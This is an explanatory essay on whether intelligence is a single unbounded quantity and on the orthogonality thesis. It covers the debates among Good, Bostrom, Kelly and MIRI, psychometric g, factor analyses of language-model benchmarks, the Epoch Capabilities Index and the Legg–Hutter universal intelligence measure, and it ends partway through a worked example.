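# Is intelligence one quantity without a limit, and what does the orthogonality thesis claim?

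## What is being claimed about intelligence

Intelligence is a loose name for the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century. Since the 1960s, writers have also asked what would happen if a machine had far more of it than any person. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Much of the argument over superintelligence depends on what "intelligence" means. It involves at least five claims about intelligence, and people on both sides tend to accept or reject several of them at once.

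1. A single scale can rank people, animals and machines by intelligence. A teacher who adds up marks in ten subjects gets a ranking of this sort, and can still admit that doubling the weight of music would reorder the class.
2. The ranking reflects the systems themselves and not the tests that somebody happened to choose. A person could believe this and also think that the only thing separating high from low is how quickly each gets through the same steps.
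3. A higher place means better thinking, and not just faster thinking. Someone who is sure that a human thinks better than a dog, and not merely faster, may still doubt that humans, dogs and octopuses fit on one line.
4. The scale has no upper limit. A chess player can believe in a single scale of chess skill and also believe that it ends at perfect play.
5. A place on the scale does not fix what a system ultimately pursues. Two equally strong chess programs could have opposite aims, one to win and one to lose, and a person can grant that without thinking that chess skill goes on for ever.

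### From Good to Kelly

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea of a machine beyond human intelligence its standard form. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He thought ultraintelligence involved more than speed. In a remark included in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he said that computers would probably run about a million times faster than the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would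 probably still need to do many things in parallel.

Good's definition does not use a scale. To apply it, we compare the machine with the best person at geometry, then with the best person at law, and so on, without combining the results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, published three decades later, does not use a scale either. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are worse than a person at many others, such as holding a conversation.

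Bostrom introduced the single scale to describe how fast such a machine might improve. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* places mouse, village idiot and Einstein along one line and gives equations for the growth of intelligence. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the book treats intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity" with a single well-defined value, though a footnote allows that the finite size of the universe would bound it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, defended Bostrom. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) quotes Bostrom's caveats that the equations are only illustrations, that physical limits would stop the growth, and that a profile of many abilities could replace the single number. Davis had expected Bostrom to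 call the single dimension a simplification, but objected that the forecast of a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence depends on it.

Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) makes a general case against superintelligence. It lists five assumptions behind the fear of a takeover: that AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate, that engineers will make it general-purpose, that they can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that a superintelligence could then solve most of our problems. Kelly rejects all five, and neither the assumptions nor his replies concern an AI's goals. He argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that human minds are not general-purpose and AIs won't be either. He also argues that cost will constrain the copying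 of human thought into other materials, that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Kelly's best evidence comes from animals. There is no scientific basis for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could match. His argument about limits is weaker. He reasons that intelligence should be finite because temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, and he asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum. Cosmologists do not know whether space is finite. Even if intelligence has a limit, it could be far above us. A reader's comment under an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter that sided with Kelly, compares such a limit to the speed of light, which bounds every machine but leaves room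 for machines that are very fast by human standards. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers had already listed the idea that humans are at a limit point as a possible objection, but he gave it little plausibility.

Kelly also appeals to trade-offs, comparing an all-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. The Intrinsic Perspective supports him with David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which establish that any algorithm's advantage on one class of problems comes with a disadvantage on another. However, the theorems cover all possible problems and give no extra weight to the ones that actually arise. As the same commenter points out, humans are better than lizards at many kinds of practical problems, and the theorems don't rule that out. The essay's 2017 text described a world in which separate AIs fly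 planes and filter email. In a later update, its author accepts that individual systems now do well across many tasks and expects human-equivalent general AI within a lifetime, but still rules out true superintelligence.

### Smarter without a number

In his first denial, Kelly reasons that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" means nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe, agree that intelligence has many dimensions but reject his conclusion. On a page titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they answer that intelligence is not a scalar, meaning a quantity that one number describes. They grant that more computing hardware will not always produce a smarter AI and that a smarter AI will not always be more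 powerful. But they argue that humans outclass chimpanzees so thoroughly that the difference is one of quality, even though animal intelligence is not a scalar either, and that machines could outclass people in the same way.

They are right about the inference, and a few invented scores show why. Suppose a human gets 9 for tool use, 9 for language and 3 for remembering hiding places, a chimpanzee gets 4, 2 and 3, and a squirrel gets 1, 0 and 9. The human does at least as well as the chimpanzee on every test and better on two, so the human ranks higher however anyone weights the tests. The human and the squirrel can't be ranked until someone decides how much remembering hiding places counts. Mathematicians call an ordering like this, in which only some pairs can be ranked, a partial order. Good's definition requires only a machine that ranks above every human however the tests are weighted,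 and Bostrom's requires nearly that. Kelly can still say that the trade-offs will prevent any machine from doing so, but that is a prediction about engineering, and it can be true or false only if the phrase "smarter than humans" means something.

The chimpanzee comparison shows that there is one large gap in intelligence below us, but leaves open whether there is another above us. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the moon landing, but that took centuries of accumulated knowledge and a very large organization, so it is not a clean measure of one human brain's advantage over one chimpanzee brain. Davis notes that an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no comparable mastery over it, and asks why the same might not be true of a supercomputer and a human. MIRI replies that the advantages a machine could have over a human, beginning with speed, are much larger than any difference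 between an elephant and a mouse.

### What kind of scale

Even if someone found a defensible way to rank every system by intelligence, the result would be an ordinal scale, which gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. "Twice as much" has a meaning only on a ratio scale, which also has a true zero and a constant unit, as mass and duration do. If two systems score 10 and 20 on an ordinal scale, the scores can all be squared because squaring keeps their order. The scores become 100 and 400, which would make the second system four times as intelligent as the first instead of twice. Taking base-10 logarithms of the original scores also keeps the order but gives 1 and about 1.3, so the ratio changes again although the systems are the same.

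Chalmers notes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend a good deal on intuition.

Rescaling also complicates the claim that intelligence has no limit. If each score *x* is replaced with *x*/(1 + *x*), scores of 1, 10 and 1,000 become 0.5, 0.91 and 0.999. The order stays the same, but scores that could grow without limit now never reach 1. Whether scores run to infinity therefore depends on the scale. Whether there is a best possible system does not depend on the scale, and neither does whether a given task has a ceiling, meaning a level of performance that no system can exceed, however intelligent it is.

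We may also learn little about a system from its intelligence score. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He writes that we would still have no idea what it could do, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that are superb at IQ questions and not much else.

### Faster and better

Speed, meaning how fast a given way of thinking runs, is the one part of intelligence that can be measured on a ratio scale, because time can. Quality is how good the way of thinking is at a fixed speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, but it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of the person's thinking by ten would mean.

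The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that thinks better. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight.

Writers also disagree about how much speed alone is worth. Davis says that running faster only saves time, since a machine that is ten times slower can do the same things for anybody willing to wait. MIRI accepts the arithmetic and finds it alarming, because a scientist who thought a million times faster than a human would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Those figures apply only to work that consists of thinking. MIRI concedes that when a discovery needs a new particle accelerator, the time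 needed to build it may limit how fast the work goes. Kelly uses the same example to argue against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back.

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machine minds could be faster than ours but denies that they could be better in kind. He argues in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware is limited only in speed and memory, and people could extend both with the same technology that the machines use. On this view, no AI could have concepts that humans are inherently unable to grasp. (Patel doubts that brains are so easy to extend.) Deutsch still allows for the difference in quality between animals and people that Vinge's dog illustrates, but he places it in the program. He thinks an ape's brain could in principle run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron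 by neuron. He rejects the idea that AIs could differ from people in the same way.

### Goals, and three senses of one word

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For example, Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, describes an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Getting access to the beach would be an instrumental goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in that paper to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. His orthogonality thesis depends on this instrumental sense of the word. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper about the thesis, says that "intelligence" has too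 many connotations and prefers "efficiency".

One detailed criticism of *Superintelligence* is that the book uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the mental work that humans do, a quantity on a single dimension, and the instrumental skill just described. According to this criticism, different steps of the argument depend on different senses. An AI is sure to be good at designing AIs, and at persuasion, hacking and science, only if intelligence covers everything humans can do. Growth that feeds on itself, as the equations describe it, requires a single quantity that can grow. An absurd final goal is easy to believe in an agent that has only instrumental skill, but much harder to believe in one that can also do everything else humans do, including reflecting on what makes a life good and questioning its own aims.

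The part of the objection about a single quantity has a fair answer, since an AI could improve several abilities at once and Bostrom had said that the single dimension was not essential. Defenders still need to give a reason to think those abilities would rise together. The part about goals is harder to dismiss, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom. A defender can point to people who were gifted at moral philosophy or at reading others and still wanted terrible things. The main dispute over the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips, is whether the same could be true of a mind far beyond ours.

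Different evidence bears on each of the five claims. The evidence on whether intelligence has a single scale, and whether that scale is objective, consists of the test scores of people and AI models, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence, and the accuracy with which language models predict text. Chess, Go and checkers show how much extra speed helps. The physics of a one-kilogram computer, the mathematics of matrix multiplication and weather forecasting each set a different kind of limit. The evidence on goals is the paperclip maximizer, the arguments over whether a highly intelligent agent would give up a foolish goal, and experiments in which researchers retrain language models to pursue different goals.

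## Test scores: the general factor in people and in AI models

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English, mathematics and music. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in almost every collection of mental tests. In people, the correlation between two tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that one score is no help in predicting the other and 1 means that it predicts the other exactly.

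If ability in languages came at the expense of ability in mathematics, as Kevin Kelly's comparison with a Swiss Army knife might suggest, the correlation between them would be negative. The correlations are instead positive, which is the best evidence that a single scale can rank people by intelligence.

### From correlations to one number

Spearman supposed that every mental test draws on one general ability, which he called *g*, and also on something specific to that test. For scores in standard units, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, his model is:

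score on a test = loading × *g* + specific part

A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two tests have only *g* in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a memory test 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and memory at 0.48, and arithmetic and memory at 0.42. The square of a loading is the fraction of a test's variance (the spread in its scores) that *g* accounts for. Here the fractions are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, so *g* accounts for about half of the variance overall.

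Nobody can observe *g* directly, so factor analysis infers the loadings from the correlations between tests. To find the loading for vocabulary, we multiply its correlations with the other two tests and divide by the correlation between those two, which gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The loading is the square root of that, 0.8. A person's estimated *g* is a weighted average of their scores, in which tests with higher loadings count for more.

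Three tests are too few to check the theory, because we can usually find three loadings that fit any three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations and only four loadings, so the theory can fail. If we add a fourth test with a loading of 0.5, it has to correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 if the theory is right. A single factor usually doesn't fit large batteries of tests exactly. Verbal tests, for instance, correlate with one another more strongly than *g* alone predicts. Many psychologists therefore use a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores.

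### Other ways to get the same correlations

Test scores can show a general factor even if the mind has no general ability. In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed how the factor could arise from chance overlap between tests. He imagined that the mind contains a great many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 100 elements, and the vocabulary test uses 64 of them and the arithmetic test 49. On average the two tests will share about 31. The correlation between them is the number they share divided by the square root of 64 × 49, which comes to 0.56. If the memory test uses 36 elements, its correlations with the other two are 0.48 and 0.42. These correlations are the same as those in Spearman's model, so factor analysis would give the same loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, even though this mind has no general ability.

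In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, a theory in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated during development because they help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more mathematics from a textbook, and a child who reasons well gets more out of reading. If each of two abilities ends up at a level set by its own independent resources plus 0.3 times the level of the other, the correlation between them is 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55.

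Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It is closer to Thomson's theory, but the overlap is less random. Each test needs some processes that are specific to words, numbers or shapes, and others, such as control of attention, that most tests need. Someone with poor control of attention will do badly on many tests, however good their specific processes are, so scores on those tests rise and fall together.

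The correlations can't show which theory is right. Factor analysis uses only the table of correlations, and no calculation on that table can distinguish between theories that predict the same one. Testing more people only makes the table more precise. Other evidence could help, such as training people in one ability and seeing which others improve. On Thomson's theory, scores should improve only on tests that use the trained elements, while mutualism predicts that the gain will gradually spread to other abilities.

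Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes it. The pattern is well established. Estimates of *g* from different batteries of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance, education and health. These facts fit the rival theories as well as the single-capacity theory, whose defenders often cite them. In Thomson's model, two large batteries would draw on mostly the same elements, so they would rank people in nearly the same order. Similarly, a stock market index agrees closely with other indexes and is useful to know, but it doesn't cause share prices to rise.

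### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score shows how a person ranks against others of the same age. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people, rank them within their age groups, and fit the ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 115 is therefore higher than that of about 84% of people, and an IQ of 130 is higher than that of about 98%. As raw scores rose through much of the twentieth century, test makers kept resetting the average to 100.

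IQ is an ordinal scale with no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Equal gaps in IQ are not necessarily equal differences in ability either, because the test makers chose to fit the scores to a bell curve.

A rank also depends on the size of the population. About one person in a billion would have an IQ of 190, and about one in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, but far fewer than 76 billion people are alive. Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 would be 424 standard deviations above the average, a score expected of one person in a population whose size is a number about 39,000 digits long. Nobody could write or calibrate a test to measure such a score.

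Researchers have also found general factors in other species, including dogs, orangutans and mice. Each factor ranks members of one species on tests suited to that species, and cannot be used to rank a dog against an orangutan. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a similar point about machines in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that does not establish that they have human-level general intelligence. If IQ puzzles are informative about people, it is because skill at them correlates with other skills in people. Researchers need data on AI models to find out whether the same is true of them.

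### The same method applied to AI models

Researchers do a factor analysis of AI models by treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring models) as a test. In an early attempt, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much bigger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73 and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance,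 both well above the human figures.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so chance affected their scores less than it affects people's. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The battery was also narrow. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single collection of exam questions called MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. A single factor fitted the scores poorly, and to get an acceptable fit the researchers had to add a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and make allowances for three pairs of closely related tests. They called the main factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned.

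Studies of newer models have found a general factor that is about as strong or stronger. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% in another dataset, although its statistical check allowed for as many as three factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard in July 2026. Some models appeared more than once, at different reasoning settings. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounted for 79% of it.

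These studies compare language models with one another, and as with dogs and orangutans, the general factor is a property of the population tested. A chess program that gets the top score at chess and zero on everything else would fit the pattern badly, and a sample with many such programs might have no general factor at all.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, but AI models rarely have. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right, and old models never take the newer benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, works around these gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table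 would hold.

The method gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is then:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means a small gain in capability takes a model from getting most of the questions wrong to getting most of them right.

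This invented example shows how the formula connects models that have never taken the same tests. Every slope is 1, and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

1. Model A scores 88% on the easy benchmark. The curve reaches 88% at 2, so A's capability is 2.
2. Model A scores 73% on a medium benchmark. The curve reaches 73% at 1, so the medium benchmark must be 1 below A, at a difficulty of 1.
3. Model B, which never took the easy benchmark, scores 88% on the medium one. That puts B 2 above it, at a capability of 3.
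4. Model B scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is also 3.

The formula now predicts that A would score 27% on the hard benchmark, though A has never taken it. Real scores are noisy and no set of values fits them all exactly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that gave the smallest squared errors. They dropped models with three or fewer scores because those models link too few benchmarks.

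The researchers also had to fix the units, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. They gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 a year. Epoch AI's public version of the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. As with Celsius, the zero is arbitrary, and the sizes of the gaps between models depend on the choice of curve.

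Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the single number rather than discovered it. They could still check how well it predicts scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance. The index also tracked the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long people take to do them. This measure was not in the table, and the index accounted for 85% of the variance in its logarithm. One number therefore gives a good deal of information about a language model, but it depends on which benchmarks are in the table. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

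### What the common factor reflects

A psychologist who tested children aged 4 to 14 together would find strong correlations between vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing a ball, because older children are better at all three. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Studies of language models usually mix old and new models, and Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks and removed the part of each score that release date predicted. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made the same adjustment in a larger sample, and the main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. So release date accounts for some of the general factor but far from all of it. The adjustment may even remove too much, because part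 of what it removes is the real improvement in ability between older and newer models.

A language model's size, meaning the number of parameters that training adjusts, raises a similar problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 72% of their shared variance. Model size predicted nearly half of the variation in that factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about what psychologists find in people. But if bigger networks do better on everything because they learn better, then size is a cause of general ability, and removing its effect also removes some of the differences in general ability that the factor is meant to measure.

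Kearns also built a statistical model that allowed for size and used an S-shaped curve for the scores. It had three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor. Kearns attributes this to separating size from ability. However, a version with the same curve and no allowance for size had almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve's change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so even the number of large factors can depend on how researchers scale the scores.

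Training data is harder to adjust for, because outsiders don't know exactly what most models were trained on. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more of the text will do better on many benchmarks. This explanation is close to Thomson's theory, with the facts and procedures in the text as the small elements.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analyzes the data behind the index to find what remains after the general factor. The first component captured about half of the variance. The second was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest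 were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

The same article describes two ways a general factor could arise. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves results on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and have to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become outstanding at mathematics as a result. The amount developers spend on specialized training data also supports the contingent case, but it is not conclusive, because training on one specialty may still help with others.

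The difference matters for Davis's objection that reaching superhuman intelligence quickly depends on a single quantity. In the deep case, something like that quantity exists. In the contingent case, models could still surpass people at everything, but each ability would need its own data and effort, and progress in one would do less to speed up the others.

Krakauer argues that models are already becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer treats this result as provisional because the later group had only four models. Krakauer also found that once the first component was removed from five benchmarks, the remaining parts of the scores had an average correlation of −0.24, and took this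 as a sign of underlying specialization. Most of that negative average follows from the calculation itself, because the first component was close to a plain average of the five scores, and what is left after subtracting an average must sum to zero. Five quantities that sum to zero and vary equally must have an average correlation of −0.25. The pattern among the pairs is more informative: competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

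Zhu also tested the single number by hiding each of four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, one at a time, and predicting its scores from the other 11. The four did not form a factor of their own. But under the prediction methods that worked best, three factors predicted their scores better than one did, lowering squared error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1. Under other methods, the single factor predicted better. So one number leaves out some information, but not much for predicting the scores of current language models.

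### Questions that are easy for people

Factor analysis does not detect a weakness that every model shares, because correlations depend on differences between test takers. If all language models were equally bad at counting coffee mugs, their mug-counting scores would not correlate with any other scores, and the general factor would look just as strong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test that Google researchers built to find such weaknesses. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The question each group started from had to be easy for people without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd from a model otherwise so capable. At least one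 of five test models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

Of the 18 models the researchers then examined, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Weaker models dropped much further, by up to 80 percentage points from their best-case scores. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols.

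The researchers chose these questions because models had failed similar ones, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. They do show that different tasks are difficult for people and for models. We can assume that a research mathematician can count mugs, but the models that fail these questions belong to a generation that wins programming contests and helps to prove theorems. A scale like Epoch AI's gives each benchmark one difficulty for every test taker, which can't be right for both people and models if people count mugs easily and models can't do it reliably.

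Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this mixture of superhuman ability and surprising error "strange intelligence". They argue that a system can make a silly mistake and still have general intelligence, or get a high IQ score without having it. They also reject any single scale, because they think any way of weighting all the possible goals and environments would be arbitrary. But as with the human and the squirrel, the weights affect a comparison only when each side is better at something.

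## A formal definition with a highest score: the Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already looked for a non-arbitrary weighting. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turn that definition into a formula that scores every possible agent.

### The formula

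In this framework, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and a right guess earns a reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The rewards give the agent its goal, so researchers can set it to play chess or solve a maze without explaining the rules in words.

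The score adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer program could simulate:

score = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. For comparison, a string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print it, while a long random string has a large K because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The weight 2^(−K) halves with each extra bit, so an environment whose program is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight.

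There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests already reward people for following this rule. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is questionable because a rule for choosing between hypotheses doesn't imply that simple tasks should count for more than complicated ones.

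The weights fall very steeply as programs get longer. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score because it could only play chess. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long, perfect chess adds less than 10^(−300) to an agent's score. Medicine and law would presumably need longer programs and add even less. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do, and they suggest a human might not score high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

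### AIXI and the highest score

Legg and Hutter write their programs in binary for an idealized computer called the reference machine. No program may be the beginning of another. If 0 is a program, for instance, no other program can start with 0, but 10 and 110 could both be programs. These three have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to less than 1, and this rule keeps the total weight of any collection of programs at or below 1. Since V is also never more than 1, no agent can score more than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add that every agent scores strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give no reward and others give the full reward, whatever the agent does.

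The number 1 is a convention that comes from capping the rewards, but the formula has a best agent whatever scale is used. Hutter had already described this agent and called it AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with a starting probability of 2^(−K). After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that predicted something else. It then calculates the average reward each possible plan would bring across the environments, takes the first step of the best plan, and repeats the process.

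AIXI maximizes the same average that the formula measures, so no agent can score higher. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. By the 13th note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to the 13th. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

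No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, so a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this is not straightforward. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get as close to AIXI's score as we like. Their proof uses a table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to some number of steps. The longer the table, the less reward is left to gain or lose after it runs out. There is therefore no best computable agent, just as there is no largest number below 1. The proof doesn't help us build such agents, because even if someone knew what AIXI would do, a table for 100 steps with two possible observations at each step would have more than 10^30 entries.

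If this definition is right, intelligence has a top, though the definition leaves open how far below it people are.

The definition also ignores how long an agent takes to choose its actions. The agent and the environment take turns, so a machine that runs a million times faster but chooses the same actions gets the same score. Legg and Hutter think efficiency matters to engineers but is not part of intelligence. An agent does benefit, however, from needing fewer observations to learn.

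The definition is less successful at separating skill from goals. Leike and Hutter describe a variant of AIXI that plans in the same way but tries to minimize its reward. The two agents are equally intelligent in Bostrom's instrumental sense, since they are equally good at choosing means to their ends. But the variant has the lowest Legg–Hutter score of any agent. The measure can compare the skill of two agents only if both seek reward.

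### The choice of reference machine

The Legg–Hutter score also depends on which reference machine runs the programs. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in them, and agent B earns 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Their scores are equal:

A: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.5875

B: 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.5875

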